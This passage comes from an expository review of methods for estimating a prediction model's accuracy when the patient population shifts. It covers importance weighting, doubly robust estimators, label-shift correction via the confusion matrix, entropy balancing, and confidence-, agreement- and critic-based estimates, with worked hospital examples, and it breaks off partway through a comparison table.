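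This evidence is weaker than it appears from the interval. Only 16 of the validations, covering 11 models, concerned diagnosis. The F-test that van Amsterdam used assumes independent, normally distributed changes, but many validations concern the same model. The measure also magnifies changes in weak models, because a fall of 0.05 counts as a 12.5% loss from an AUC of 0.90 but a 50% loss from 0.60. The comparison did not adjust for original AUC or study size, and differences in either could make one group look more variable.

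The causal labels are also crude, as van Amsterdam acknowledges. Many diagnostic models use age, which can cause a disease but is never an effect of it. And the registry had no quantitative data on calibration, so half of the theory went untested.

A prognostic model's AUC can also change for reasons other than the mix of patients. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) discusses 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUC was 0.76 in the original data and 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the median in new data to 0.68. More uniform groups of patients therefore explained about a third of the loss, and the rest had other causes.

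### Evidence against the expected pattern

Prognostic models followed over time often show the opposite of what the theorem predicts. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, performed in 317,292 British and Irish operations between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6% while mortality had fallen to 2.8%. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. Models that predict kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals also overestimated risk by a growing margin over nine years, while their AUC stayed near 0.75.

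The theorem's premise failed here, so this result doesn't contradict it. Patients were sicker according to EuroSCORE's inputs, yet fewer of them died, so P(Y|X) must have changed. Anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026) found a similar pattern in Polish intensive-care units, where a model kept its discrimination in later years but began to predict too many deaths. In *Validation is not enough* (2026), which followed clinical AI systems after deployment, calibration deteriorated earlier and further than discrimination. For a prognostic model in long use, a changed mechanism may well be a bigger threat than a changed mix of patients.

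The diagnostic half has a similar problem, because sensitivity and specificity can vary with prevalence. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests. The odds that a sick patient tested positive were 1.47 times as high in the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence as in the quarter with the lowest, and the odds that a healthy patient tested negative were 0.47 times as high. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the lowest quarter would therefore have 85% and 81% in the highest. One explanation is that places with more disease also see more severe disease, which is easier to detect. If so, P(X|Y) changes along with P(Y), because the sick patients differ in severity.

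A fixed correction for prevalence would not solve this. In *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025) compared 13 tests before and after referral to a specialist. Sensitivity before referral ranged from 22 percentage points lower to 30 points higher than after referral, with no general pattern. Many of these estimates are imprecise. Seven of the tests were signs or symptoms, and for six of those the confidence intervals for the two settings overlapped.

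### An earlier test with simulated patients

Fehr and colleagues compared causes and consequences as model inputs in 2023, before van Amsterdam's paper. They used their equations for cognitive impairment to generate artificial populations of 10,000 people. They trained models on one population and tested them on others that differed in age, gene frequency or the mechanism for tau, a protein in the spinal fluid.

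The contrast was largest when mean age fell from 73 to 35. The average calibration gap grew by 0.009 for a logistic regression that used direct causes of impairment and by 0.300, or 30 percentage points, for one that used consequences. When only the frequency of a risk gene changed, the difference between the two models was just 0.008. AUC changed little, mostly by 0.03 or less, and in no consistent direction.

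The results for causes fit the theorem, but those for consequences don't test its diagnostic half cleanly. Impairment was almost as common in the younger population (68.3%) as in the original one (70.0%), so label shift cannot account for an error of 30 points. Yet the average score on a cognitive test, one of the consequences used as inputs, rose from 27.3 to 29.6. Age was affecting the inputs in ways other than through impairment, so P(X|Y) had changed.

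The choice of algorithm mattered too. Random forests and boosted trees were poorly calibrated to begin with, and their calibration shifted noticeably even when they used only causes as predictors. The theorem does not cover such models. Logistic regression had an advantage because Fehr and colleagues generated the data from linear equations. It could extrapolate to people of 35, although the study behind those equations had enrolled nobody under 55. That extrapolation might fail with real patients.

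### Interpreting a measure that moves

Van Amsterdam concludes that stable discrimination and calibration at a new hospital are less reassuring than evaluators usually think, because the two hospitals may simply have similar patients, which doesn't test the model much. For a diagnostic model, a stable AUC with changed calibration is a good sign. Prevalence has probably changed, and the model still separates sick from healthy patients, although it needs recalibrating at the new hospital. For a prognostic model, the corresponding good sign is stable calibration with a changed AUC.

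This rule is sensible as long as the evaluator checks which measure changed. EuroSCORE's AUC was stable but its calibration was not. That pattern would be encouraging in a diagnostic model, but in a prognostic model like EuroSCORE it is a warning that the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, or that an important unrecorded variable has changed.

Stable calibration and AUC are also weaker evidence that two populations are similar than van Amsterdam suggests. If the share of older people in the heart attack example rises from 20% to 50%, the predicted risks remain exact and the AUC stays at 0.70, but sensitivity rises from 56% to 83% and specificity falls from 84% to 56%. A clinic that relied on calibration and AUC would miss that the share of healthy people it flags had risen from 16% to 44%. Directly comparing the inputs and the frequency of the outcome between the two populations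 would reveal the change.

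## Estimating performance from unlabelled target data by reweighting

The evaluator who predicted 78% for year 4 multiplied the old accuracy in each age group by the group's new share. This is easy with two groups, but real records contain dozens of inputs, and often no two patients have the same values, so there are no groups to count. Importance weighting does the same calculation patient by patient. Each labelled source patient gets an importance weight, which is the frequency of similar patients in the target divided by their frequency in the source. Patients therefore count for more if similar patients are more common in the target.

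*Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) describes how to estimate a model's performance in the target population by reweighting when outcomes are available only for the source.

### From pooled records to an estimate

The evaluator pools the inputs of the source test records with those of the target records and marks where each record came from. The evaluator then trains a second model, often a logistic regression, to predict from the inputs whether a record belongs to the target. This model gives the odds that each source test record belongs to the target. The evaluator multiplies the original model's error on each source test record by these odds, adds up the products and divides by the number of target records.

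Suppose the hospital has 1,000 labelled source records and 1,000 unlabelled records from year 4. The pool contains 800 younger patients from the source and 400 from the target, so a younger patient's odds of belonging to the target are 400/800 = 0.5. There are 200 older patients from the source and 600 from the target, which gives odds of 3. The hospital's model was wrong for 80 of the younger source patients and 60 of the older ones. The estimated error rate in year 4 is therefore

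(80 × 0.5 + 60 × 3) / 1,000 = 22%,

and the estimated accuracy is 78%, as before.

With only 500 target records, the odds would halve to 0.25 and 1.5, but the number the evaluator divides by would halve too. The estimate doesn't depend on what fraction of each population the samples cover, which is useful because evaluators seldom know these fractions.

An evaluator could instead estimate how common each combination of inputs is in each population and divide one frequency by the other. Steingrimsson and colleagues prefer the odds because these frequencies are hard to estimate when there are many inputs, whereas many established methods can predict which of two groups a record belongs to.

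### Deriving the formula

The method needs two conditions. The first is a stable P(Y|X), as in covariate shift. The second is overlap, meaning that every kind of case in the target can also occur in the source. Write P for the source distribution, P* for the target distribution, and h(x) for the average loss among source cases with inputs x. The expected loss in the target is the average loss at each x, weighted by how common x is there:

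R(f, P*) = Σₓ P*(x) E*[ℓ(f(X), Y) | X = x].

At a given x, the prediction f(x) is fixed, so the loss varies only with Y. Because Y has the same distribution at that x in both populations, the average loss is the same too, and h(x) can replace the unknown term. Overlap ensures that h(x) exists for every x the target contains. Multiplying and dividing by P(x) then gives

R(f, P*) = Σₓ P*(x) h(x) = Σₓ P(x) w(x) h(x) = E[w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)], where w(x) = P*(x)/P(x).

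The last expression averages over the source, where outcomes are available. The odds from the pooled records equal w(x) times the ratio of target to source records, and dividing by the number of target records removes that ratio.

The derivation requires the true relation between inputs and outcome to be stable, even if that relation is unknown. The predictive model does not have to be correct. If it has the wrong form or ignores an important input, its mistakes still appear in the source losses.

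Steingrimsson and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data in which the outcome follows a curve and becomes noisier as the single input grows. Large values of the input are more common in the target. A model with the correct curve had a mean squared error of 45.8 in the target, and a straight line had 66.3. Unweighted source data gave estimates of 22.5 and 34.5, about half the actual target errors, while the weighted estimates averaged 45.8 and 66.3. The simulation favours the method, because the logistic regression used to estimate the weights had exactly the right form.

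Weighting can also change which model looks best. The simulation included a second straight line, fitted with extra weight on cases that resemble the target. Its unweighted source error was higher than the first line's (43.6 against 34.5), but its true error in the target was lower (58.0 against 66.3). The weighted estimates ranked the two lines correctly.

### Which inputs the weights need

Steingrimsson and colleagues call a variable a prediction error modifier if a given model's average error changes with it. Age is one for the hospital model, which is wrong for 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. If the model were equally accurate in both groups, a shift toward older patients would not affect its overall accuracy. Whether a variable is a prediction error modifier depends on the model and the error measure, so a variable that affects one model's squared error may not affect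 another's.

The weights may need to depend on inputs that the model doesn't use. In the earlier diagram, where age affects the disease and the disease affects the test result, P(disease | test) changes as the patient population gets older, but P(disease | age, test) does not. An evaluator can still assess a model that uses only the test result if the weights depend on both age and the test result.

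The weights can leave out inputs that don't affect the error. Leest and colleagues mention estimating weights from groups of cases chosen for their relevance to the model's loss, which avoids modelling every input. They also point out that most research on estimating performance without labels relies on strong assumptions about where a change comes from, which is a problem when the population changes at the same time as faults occur in the data.

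### Equal averages are not enough

Weighting can misestimate mean squared error even when the average outcome at each x is the same in both populations, because the spread of outcomes around that average may differ. Suppose a model predicts a five-day hospital stay for a certain kind of patient, and five days is the average in both populations. If the standard deviation is one day in the source and three in the target, the mean squared error for these patients is 1 in the source and 9 in the target. Weighting would still give 1, because the source patients' errors don't include the extra variation.

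Yes-or-no outcomes don't have this problem. Their average is the probability of "yes", which fixes the whole distribution, so equal averages imply equal distributions.

### What the weights cost

The 78% estimate is less precise than the original test score. Its error rate depends mostly on 200 older patients, each of whom counts three times. A common way to express the loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

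1,000² / (800 × 0.5² + 200 × 3²) = 500.

So the 1,000 source labels give roughly the same precision as 500 labels from year 4. The standard error is then √(0.78 × 0.22 / 500), or 1.9 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for the original score. The effective sample size is a rule of thumb, since it ignores differences in accuracy between the groups. Adding up the variance group by group gives a standard error of 2.0 points.

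The 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 82%, but it accounts only for sampling error. If accuracy among older patients has fallen to 60%, the true overall accuracy is 72%, which is outside the interval. Collecting more source records would then narrow the interval around 78%, making the wrong estimate look more certain.

### A group the source never contained

Suppose that 40% of the patients in year 4 are under 65, 40% are between 65 and 89, and 20% are 90 or over, an age group the hospital had not treated before. The weights for the first two groups are 0.5 and 2. The weighted errors total 80 × 0.5 + 60 × 2 = 160, and dividing by 1,000 target records gives an error rate of 16%, or an accuracy of 84%.

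This is the best possible case. No source patient is 90 or over, so the formula includes no errors from that group, as if the model were right for all of them. Applying the same formula to correct predictions instead of errors gives an accuracy of 64%, as if the model were wrong for all of them. Dividing by the sum of the weights, which is only 800, gives 80%, as if accuracy in the new group matched the average for the other two. The true accuracy could be anywhere from 64% to 84%, and the source data can't narrow that range.

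The gap is obvious here because the weights don't add up to the number of target records. It may be harder to see when age is in years and the weights come from a logistic regression. The regression extends its curve past the oldest source patients, and a few 88-year-olds with very large weights represent everyone over 90. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026), which weights data in the other direction, from a new hospital towards the original one, also warns that weighting cannot recover regions absent from the data.

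### Modelling the loss instead

Weighting relies on a model of how likely each record is to belong to the target. Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, propose modelling the loss instead. The evaluator uses the source data to estimate h(x), the average loss at each x, then averages h(x) over the target records. In the hospital, this means assigning an error rate of 10% to 400 younger patients and 30% to 600 older ones, which again gives 22%. The two methods agree here because, with only two age groups, both can use simple group proportions and averages instead of a fitted model, but they can differ when there are many inputs.

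For a yes-or-no outcome and squared error, the evaluator only needs an estimate p of the true risk at each x, because a prediction f has expected loss p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f². This estimate has to come from a separate and preferably better model, because using the predictive model's own risks as p would mean assuming they are correct.

The doubly robust estimator of Morrison and colleagues combines the two approaches. It starts with the average predicted loss in the target and adds a correction, which is the weighted sum of the differences between actual and predicted losses in the source:

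R̂ = (1/n*) [Σ over target records ĥ(x) + Σ over source records odds(x) × (ℓ − ĥ(x))],

where n* is the number of target records and ĥ is the estimate of h. The result is correct in large samples if either the loss model or the weight model is correct.

The hospital example shows why. Suppose the evaluator's loss model overlooks age and predicts an error rate of 14% for everyone. It predicts 112 errors among the younger source patients, but there were 80, a difference of −32. It predicts 28 among the older ones, but there were 60, a difference of +32. With the correct weights, the correction is (−32 × 0.5 + 32 × 3)/1,000 = 8%, so the estimate is 14% + 8% = 22%. If instead the loss model is correct and the weights are wrong, the differences are zero in both age groups, so the correction is zero whatever the weights are, and the estimate is again 22%. If both the loss model and the weights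 overlook age, the two differences cancel out and the estimate stays at 14%, the error rate in the source.

The estimator needs only one of its two models to be correct, and its remaining error depends on the product of the two models' errors. Flexible machine-learning methods can therefore be accurate enough to give valid confidence intervals when the two models are combined, even though they converge too slowly to do so with weighting alone.

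In simulations with ten inputs, the unweighted source score understated the target loss by 12%. Omitting the squared terms from the weight model biased the weighting estimator, and omitting them from the outcome model biased the loss-based estimator. Neither omission alone biased the doubly robust estimator, but omitting the terms from both models biased all the estimates. Replacing both models with flexible curves reduced the doubly robust estimator's bias to 1.1%.

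Morrison and colleagues also applied the methods to a model that predicts lung cancer within six years. The source was 25,825 people in the half of an American screening trial that received CT scans, and the target population was everyone in the country who met the trial's entry criteria. A national health survey supplied the model's inputs for 189 of these people but no later diagnoses. The trial's participants were better educated and less ethnically diverse than the target population.

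| Estimator | Mean squared error in the target | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 0.052 | 0.0075 |
| Loss model | 0.049 | 0.0049 |
| Doubly robust | 0.049 | 0.0067 |

All three estimates were substantially higher than the unweighted score. The loss model was the most precise. The doubly robust estimator was somewhat less precise but offered protection against a wrong loss model. Nobody knows the true value, because the survey did not follow people up. When Morrison and colleagues split the trial's own data into an artificial source and target, all three methods came close to the score based on the hidden outcomes. But their split guaranteed covariate shift, so this exercise tested the statistical methods without testing whether the covariate shift assumption holds in practice.

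Reweighting also works for measures that are not simple averages of a loss. To estimate sensitivity, the evaluator computes the weighted share of source patients with the outcome whom the model flagged. For the AUC, the evaluator weights each pair of patients by the product of their two weights. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) pools several source studies. In its simulations, weighting, loss modelling and a combination of the two were nearly unbiased for six measures, including sensitivity, specificity and AUC, while the unweighted scores were off by 6% to 200%.

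*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) also uses a model's guesses at the missing outcomes. It first computes the performance measure from the weighted source labels. It then computes the same measure from the guesses, on both the target data and the weighted source data, and adjusts the first result by the difference between the two.

### Label shift and the confusion matrix

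If the disease causes the inputs and only its frequency has changed, the correct weight depends on the outcome, not the inputs. The weight is P*(Y)/P(Y), the ratio of the new frequency to the old one. Because the target data have no outcome labels, we cannot find P*(Y) by counting.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, solve this by counting the model's predictions. A prediction depends on the outcome only through the inputs. If P(X|Y) is stable, then so is the probability of each prediction given the outcome, which evaluators can measure in the source. The share of positive predictions in the target must therefore satisfy

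share positive = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

Take the infection test from before, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. In the source, 10% of patients were infected and 17% tested positive. In the target, 31% test positive. Solving for prevalence gives

(0.31 − 0.10) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 30%.

Accuracy in the target is then 0.8 × 30% + 0.9 × 70% = 87%, compared with 89% in the source.

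With more than two classes, there is one such equation for each possible prediction. These equations form the linear system μ = Cw, where μ lists the share of each prediction in the target, C is the confusion matrix, and w contains the unknown weights. The confusion matrix gives how often each combination of prediction and true outcome occurs in the source. The method requires label shift, a source that contains every class found in the target, and an invertible confusion matrix. The model doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a "soft" version that uses predicted probabilities instead of definite predictions.

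A poor model makes the estimate less precise. For the infection test, an error of one percentage point in the share of positives changes the estimated prevalence by 1/0.7, or about 1.4 points. If 50% of infected and 40% of healthy patients tested positive, the same error would change it by ten points. If the two rates were equal, the share of positives would be the same at any prevalence, and the matrix could not be inverted. The error bound that Lipton and colleagues prove grows in the same way as the matrix gets closer to being non-invertible.

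Epidemiologists published a forerunner of the correction in 1966, which Lipton and colleagues learned of after submitting their paper. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, calls the correction arguably the simplest remedy for biased counts under label shift.

Once we know the prevalence, we can calculate the whole table of predictions and outcomes. Among 1,000 target patients, there should be 240 infected patients who test positive, 60 infected who test negative, 70 healthy who test positive and 630 healthy who test negative. The method used in *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (2025) fills in such a table by solving linear equations, and any measure of accuracy can then be calculated from it. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) proves that, under label shift, accuracy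 can't fall below the model's success rate in its worst class. For the infection test, this minimum is 80% and would occur if everyone were infected.

### Assuming the wrong shift

An evaluator who assumes covariate shift would read the same 31% differently. In the source, a positive result was right 47% of the time and a negative one 97.6% of the time. Weighting by the test result keeps these figures fixed, so the estimated accuracy is

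0.31 × 47% + 0.69 × 97.6% = 82%.

The corresponding estimate of prevalence is 16%.

| Assumption | What stays fixed | Prevalence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | sensitivity and specificity | 30% | 87% |
| Covariate shift | risk after each test result | 16% | 82% |

If an epidemic has tripled the infection rate, the covariate-shift estimate puts accuracy five points too low and misses almost half of the infections. If the true change is covariate shift, the label-shift estimate is five points too high. Both assumptions fit the unlabelled data perfectly, so a larger target sample would not show which is right. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) note in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* that the type of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data. Their method avoids the choice, but it needs some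 information about outcomes in the target.

In a similar example from Lipton and colleagues, cough is the only input, and a cough is much stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic than at other times.

With more inputs, the data can sometimes rule out label shift. Label shift implies that the target inputs are a mixture of those of the source's sick and healthy patients in some new proportion, and no proportion may fit. For the infection test, the share of positives under label shift must lie between 10% and 80%. A share of 5% would imply a prevalence of −7%, so something other than prevalence must have changed, unless the low share is due to chance. Covariate shift has no such test, because it allows the inputs to change in any way.

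Published results can make the confusion-matrix method look more reliable than it is. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) observes that most reports on its performance come from controlled experiments in which the researchers created label shift themselves. The method is valid only under label shift, so these results provide little evidence of how well it works when the cause of the change is unknown.

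### When only summary statistics are available

Privacy rules often prevent a hospital from sharing patient records, though it may publish averages. In *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift*, Sheng, Sun and Huang (2026) develop two ways to use these averages. They mainly estimate the average outcome in the target, but because they assume that the whole distribution of Y given X is stable, an evaluator can substitute the model's loss for the outcome.

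The simpler way is entropy balancing, a method from research on treatment effects. It finds weights on the source patients that reproduce the published figures and are otherwise as equal as possible. If the hospital publishes only that 60% of its patients are older, the weights are again 0.5 for each younger patient and 3 for each older one. In general, the logarithm of each weight is a linear function of the variables whose averages the evaluator matches. The estimate is correct in large samples if the true weights have this form, or if the average loss is a linear function of those variables.

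Matching averages can miss differences in how variables combine. Suppose half the patients in both populations are old and half have diabetes. In the source the two are unrelated, so 25% of patients are both old and diabetic, but in the target 45% are. The model is right for 50% of old diabetics and 90% of everyone else. The published averages already match, so entropy balancing gives every patient the same weight and estimates an accuracy of 80%, while the true accuracy in the target is 72%.

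The second method of Sheng and colleagues lets the analyst choose another form for the weights, such as one with an extra term for being both old and diabetic, and fits it to the published figures, allowing for their sampling error. There must be enough figures to determine the form. If there are more than enough, the analyst can test statistically whether the form fits.

In one simulation with a yes-or-no outcome, the two populations differed in how two variables combined. The unweighted source average was 5.2 points too low. Entropy balancing was 1.9 points too low, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the truth only 76% of the time. The new method had almost no bias, and its intervals contained the truth 95% of the time, when Sheng and colleagues gave it the correct form. With a wrong form, it was about as biased as entropy balancing.

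Sheng and colleagues also tried both methods on American breast cancer records, using the averages of six characteristics to predict the target's death rate over the first 24 months. The source was 3,140 patients diagnosed in 2010 with a median household income above $75,000, and the target was 1,395 patients diagnosed in 2015 with a median household income below $40,000. Entropy balancing closed only part of the gap. They then tried three forms with an added interaction. The test rejected two, and the third, which had an interaction between tumour size and age, gave estimates close to the actual death rates.

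El-Hay and Yanover (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, apply entropy balancing directly to model performance. They also match averages reported separately for patients with and without the outcome, a breakdown that medical papers often give. This requires recorded outcomes in the target, but it lets the method capture some changes in P(Y|X). In their simulations, the effect of the inputs on the outcome changed, and the AUC fell from about 0.84 to 0.73. The estimates were off by 0.011 on average when the correlations between inputs changed little. The average error rose to 0.043 when the correlations changed a lot, because the published averages did not include them. In a later benchmark by El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, *Extensive benchmarking of a method that estimates external model performance*, 95% of the errors in AUC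 were no larger than 0.03.

### Signs of trouble

Extreme weights are the easiest sign to check. If only 20 of the hospital's 1,000 source patients were older, each would need a weight of 30 for the group to represent 60% of the target. The effective sample size would fall to 55 and the standard error would rise to about six points, even though overlap technically holds.

One response is to shrink the weights. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), which is about training models, raises the weights to a range of powers between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting) and averages the results. In the original hospital example, taking the square root of the weights would raise the effective sample size from 500 to 832 and lower the standard error from 2.0 to 1.4 points. But the estimate would move to 82%, because older patients would make up only 38% of the weighted sample. Shrinking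 the weights makes sense when chance is the larger problem, which it isn't in this example.

Poor balance is another sign. After weighting, the source should resemble the target in its averages, and also in its spread and in how inputs combine, if individual target records are available to check. If older patients still make up only 45% of the weighted source, the weight model is wrong. Sometimes no weights can produce balance, as when the published average age in the target is 92 and the oldest source patient is 89. El-Hay and Yanover treat such cases as evidence of missing overlap. Sheng and colleagues say that their algorithm can fail to converge for the same reason, but also because the weights have the wrong form or because of numerical difficulties.

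The evaluator should also vary the weight model, such as by adding squared terms and interactions or by using a more flexible method. If the hospital's typical patient over 65 used to be 70 and is now 85, weights based on exact age could give a much lower estimate than weights based on two age groups. The lower estimate would be less biased, but it would have a larger standard error because it would depend on the few 85-year-olds in the source data. If estimates from different weight models differ by more than their standard errors can explain, the evaluator should report the range.

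## Estimating accuracy from a model's confidence or from disagreement between models

Other methods estimate accuracy without a causal graph. They use a model's outputs on unlabelled target records, such as how confident its predictions are or how often a second model gives the same answer. Machine-learning researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers. The methods still need assumptions about the target, which are harder to see than the arrows in a selection diagram.

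### Identical records, different accuracies

Two versions of year 4 at the hospital could have the same 1,000 patients and the same recorded inputs but different accuracy. In one version, only the age mix has changed, and accuracy is 78%. In the other, a new treatment has also changed who falls ill, and accuracy is 72%. The model's predictions and confidence depend only on the inputs, so they are the same in both versions, and so is the model's rate of agreement with any other model. A method that uses only this information must give the same estimate for both versions, so it will be at least three points off in one of them.

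*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved a general limit on estimating accuracy. Even someone who knew the source distribution and the target's inputs perfectly could work out the accuracy of every possible classifier only if their assumptions left a single candidate for P(Y|X) in the target. Suppose two candidates remain, and they give some patients different probabilities of disease. A classifier that predicts "healthy" wherever the first candidate gives the higher probability of disease, and "disease" wherever the second does, has a higher error rate under the first candidate than under the second, and the data can't show which candidate is correct.

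Covariate shift and label shift each leave only one candidate, and the two candidates differ, so they gave different accuracies for the infection test. No single method can be right in both cases.

Knowing how often each outcome occurs would not always help either. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example with two independent inputs that follow the same bell curve. The outcome is X₁²X₂ plus noise in the old data and X₁X₂² plus noise in the new. Swapping the inputs turns one rule into the other, so the inputs and the outcome each keep their old distribution. A statistical test on 50,000 samples found no difference in either distribution.

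### Confidence

A classifier usually gives each possible class a probability and predicts the class with the highest. That highest probability is its confidence. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence over the target records, which is correct if the model is calibrated on the target.

Neural networks are often overconfident about unfamiliar data. Suppose the hospital's model is right for 90% of younger patients and 70% of older ones, but its average confidence is 95% for younger patients and 80% for older ones. Its average confidence in year 4 is then 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 80% = 86%, eight points above its true accuracy of 78%.

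The difference-of-confidences method subtracts the fall in average confidence from the source accuracy. Average confidence has fallen six points, from 92% to 86%. The source accuracy was also 86%, so the estimate is 86% − 6% = 80%. This is correct only if the model is equally overconfident on average in both populations. Here the model is more overconfident about older patients, who have become more common, so the estimate is still two points too high.

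Developers often apply temperature scaling first. They divide the model's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, and choose the constant so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled source data. The same constant may not make confidence match accuracy on the target data.

Average thresholded confidence, or ATC, the method that Garg and colleagues introduced, needs only the ranking of the model's predictions by confidence:

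1. On labelled source data, find the threshold t for which the share of records with confidence above t equals the model's accuracy.
2. Estimate target accuracy as the share of target records with confidence above t.

A variant replaces confidence with negative entropy, which is highest when the model puts all its probability on one class.

Suppose 860 of the hospital's 1,000 source records are above the threshold. The model is wrong on 60 of these and right on 60 of the 140 below the threshold. These two groups are the same size, so the share of records above the threshold equals the model's accuracy, 86%. If 780 of 1,000 year-4 records are above the threshold, ATC estimates an accuracy of 78%. This estimate is correct only if confident mistakes and unconfident correct predictions are also equally common in the target.

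ATC was a clear advance in 2022. On newly collected photographs for ImageNet, a large image benchmark, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence, both after temperature scaling. It did worse when the target contained new varieties of a known class, such as animal breeds missing from the training data. On four such benchmarks, its average error was between 6.6 and 18.3 points, compared with 4.2 to 10.3 when the varieties were familiar. Garg and colleagues also proved that ATC works in a simple artificial setting where the model relies partly on a misleading input whose correlation with the outcome changes. But if the reliable input covers a narrower range in the target, ATC overestimates accuracy.

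A model can also be confident while assigning nearly everything to a few classes. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines confidence with a measure of how evenly the predictions spread across classes. On image data, the combined measures generally followed accuracy more closely than confidence or evenness alone, though they can work less well when some classes are far more common than others. That could be a problem in a hospital where one patient in ten has the disease, because a good model should predict "healthy" most of the time, which makes its predictions uneven.

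### Agreement between models

Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points will not make exactly the same mistakes, so one method uses the share of target records on which they disagree to estimate the error rate. If they disagree about 22% of the year-4 patients, the estimated accuracy is 78%. This estimate is too high when both networks make the same mistake, because they then agree. The method is justified if the averaged predictions of many such networks are calibrated on the target. In tests by Garg and colleagues, the method was off by 17.9 points on a set of Amazon reviews, while average confidence was off by 2.4.

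Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, developed a method that doesn't require calibration. They plotted the target accuracy of many networks against their source accuracy, and did the same for the rate at which pairs of networks agree. In six of eight changes of dataset, both plots were close to straight lines, with nearly the same slope and intercept. The accuracy line requires target labels, but the agreement line does not, so an evaluator can use the second in place of the first:

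1. Collect several networks, and measure how often each pair agrees on the source and on the target.
2. Convert the rates with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which makes the lines straighter.
3. Fit a line with slope a and intercept b to the converted agreement rates.
4. Estimate target accuracy as Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b).

For instance, with a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.2, a source accuracy of 86% gives an estimate of 78%. A refined version also uses the model's agreement with each of the others on the target, and needs at least three models. These can be copies saved at different stages of a single training run, though the estimates are then slightly worse.

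The refined version had average errors of 0.3 to 3.9 points on eight datasets where agreement followed a line. The largest error was on the one dataset where the two slopes differed by more than chance would explain. On two datasets without a clear line, tissue slides and wildlife photographs, the errors were 5.5 and 5.0 points, less than half of ATC's errors.

An evaluator can check without labels whether the agreement rates follow a line, which is an advantage over the confidence methods. But the impossibility result still applies to this method. If only the disease mechanism changed and the inputs stayed the same, every pair of networks would agree as often as before, so the points would lie on a perfect line and the method would predict no loss of accuracy.

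The method also seems to work only for neural networks. For random forests, linear models and several other types of model, the agreement line had a different slope and intercept from the accuracy line. This limits the method's use for hospital and bank records, where such models are common.

### Bounding the error with a critic

Someone deciding whether a model is safe to use may prefer a lower limit on its accuracy to an estimate that could be wrong in either direction. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, look for a plausible bad case by training a second classifier, the critic. Its training rewards it for giving the same answers as the model on source records and different answers on target records. The quantity it maximises is the disagreement discrepancy:

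Δ = disagreement rate in the target − disagreement rate in the source.

If the true labels took the critic's place, these disagreement rates would be the model's error rates, and Δ would be exactly the rise in error. The bound is therefore valid if the critic's Δ is at least as large as the true rise. Under that condition, with probability at least 1 − δ,

target error ≤ source error + Δ + √((n + 4n*) ln(1/δ) / (2nn*)),

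where n and n* are the numbers of source and target records, Δ comes from those records, and none of them went into training the critic.

Suppose the critic disagrees with the hospital's model on 3% of source records and 20% of target records, so Δ is 17 points. Adding the source error of 14% gives 31%. With 1,000 records from each population and δ = 1%, the last term adds another 10.7 points, so the model should be right for at least 58% of patients. With 10,000 records from each, this lower limit rises to 66%. Both limits hold whether the true accuracy is 78% or 72%, but neither is high enough to show that the model meets a hospital's requirement of 80%.

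The critic must not be too flexible, because the bound would be useless if the critic could reverse every target prediction without affecting the source ones. Rosenfeld and Garg allow only linear functions of the network's internal features or of its logits, the class scores from which it computes probabilities. They argue that the real labels are not chosen to make the model fail, so a simple critic should usually find a worse case than the true one. But they acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, this condition is equivalent to the bound itself, so the support for it is largely experimental.

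The logit-based bound held in 75% of cases with domain-adversarial training, a way of adapting a network to new data, compared with 99% for other training methods. This exception was predictable because domain-adversarial training makes the internal features of source and target records hard to tell apart. A critic that uses those features can't easily agree with the model on one population and disagree with it on the other.

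*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, June 2025) presents a tighter version. Where source and target records look alike, the original method trains the critic to agree and disagree at once, which can make it needlessly pessimistic. Mishra and Liu train another classifier to distinguish the two populations, and reward the critic less for disagreeing on target records that resemble source records. This also requires that, among similar records, the model's error be no higher in the target than in the source.

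They compared the methods on ten image datasets and one text dataset. These results exclude domain-adversarial training:

| Method | Average distance from true accuracy | Accuracy not overestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 points | 10% of cases |
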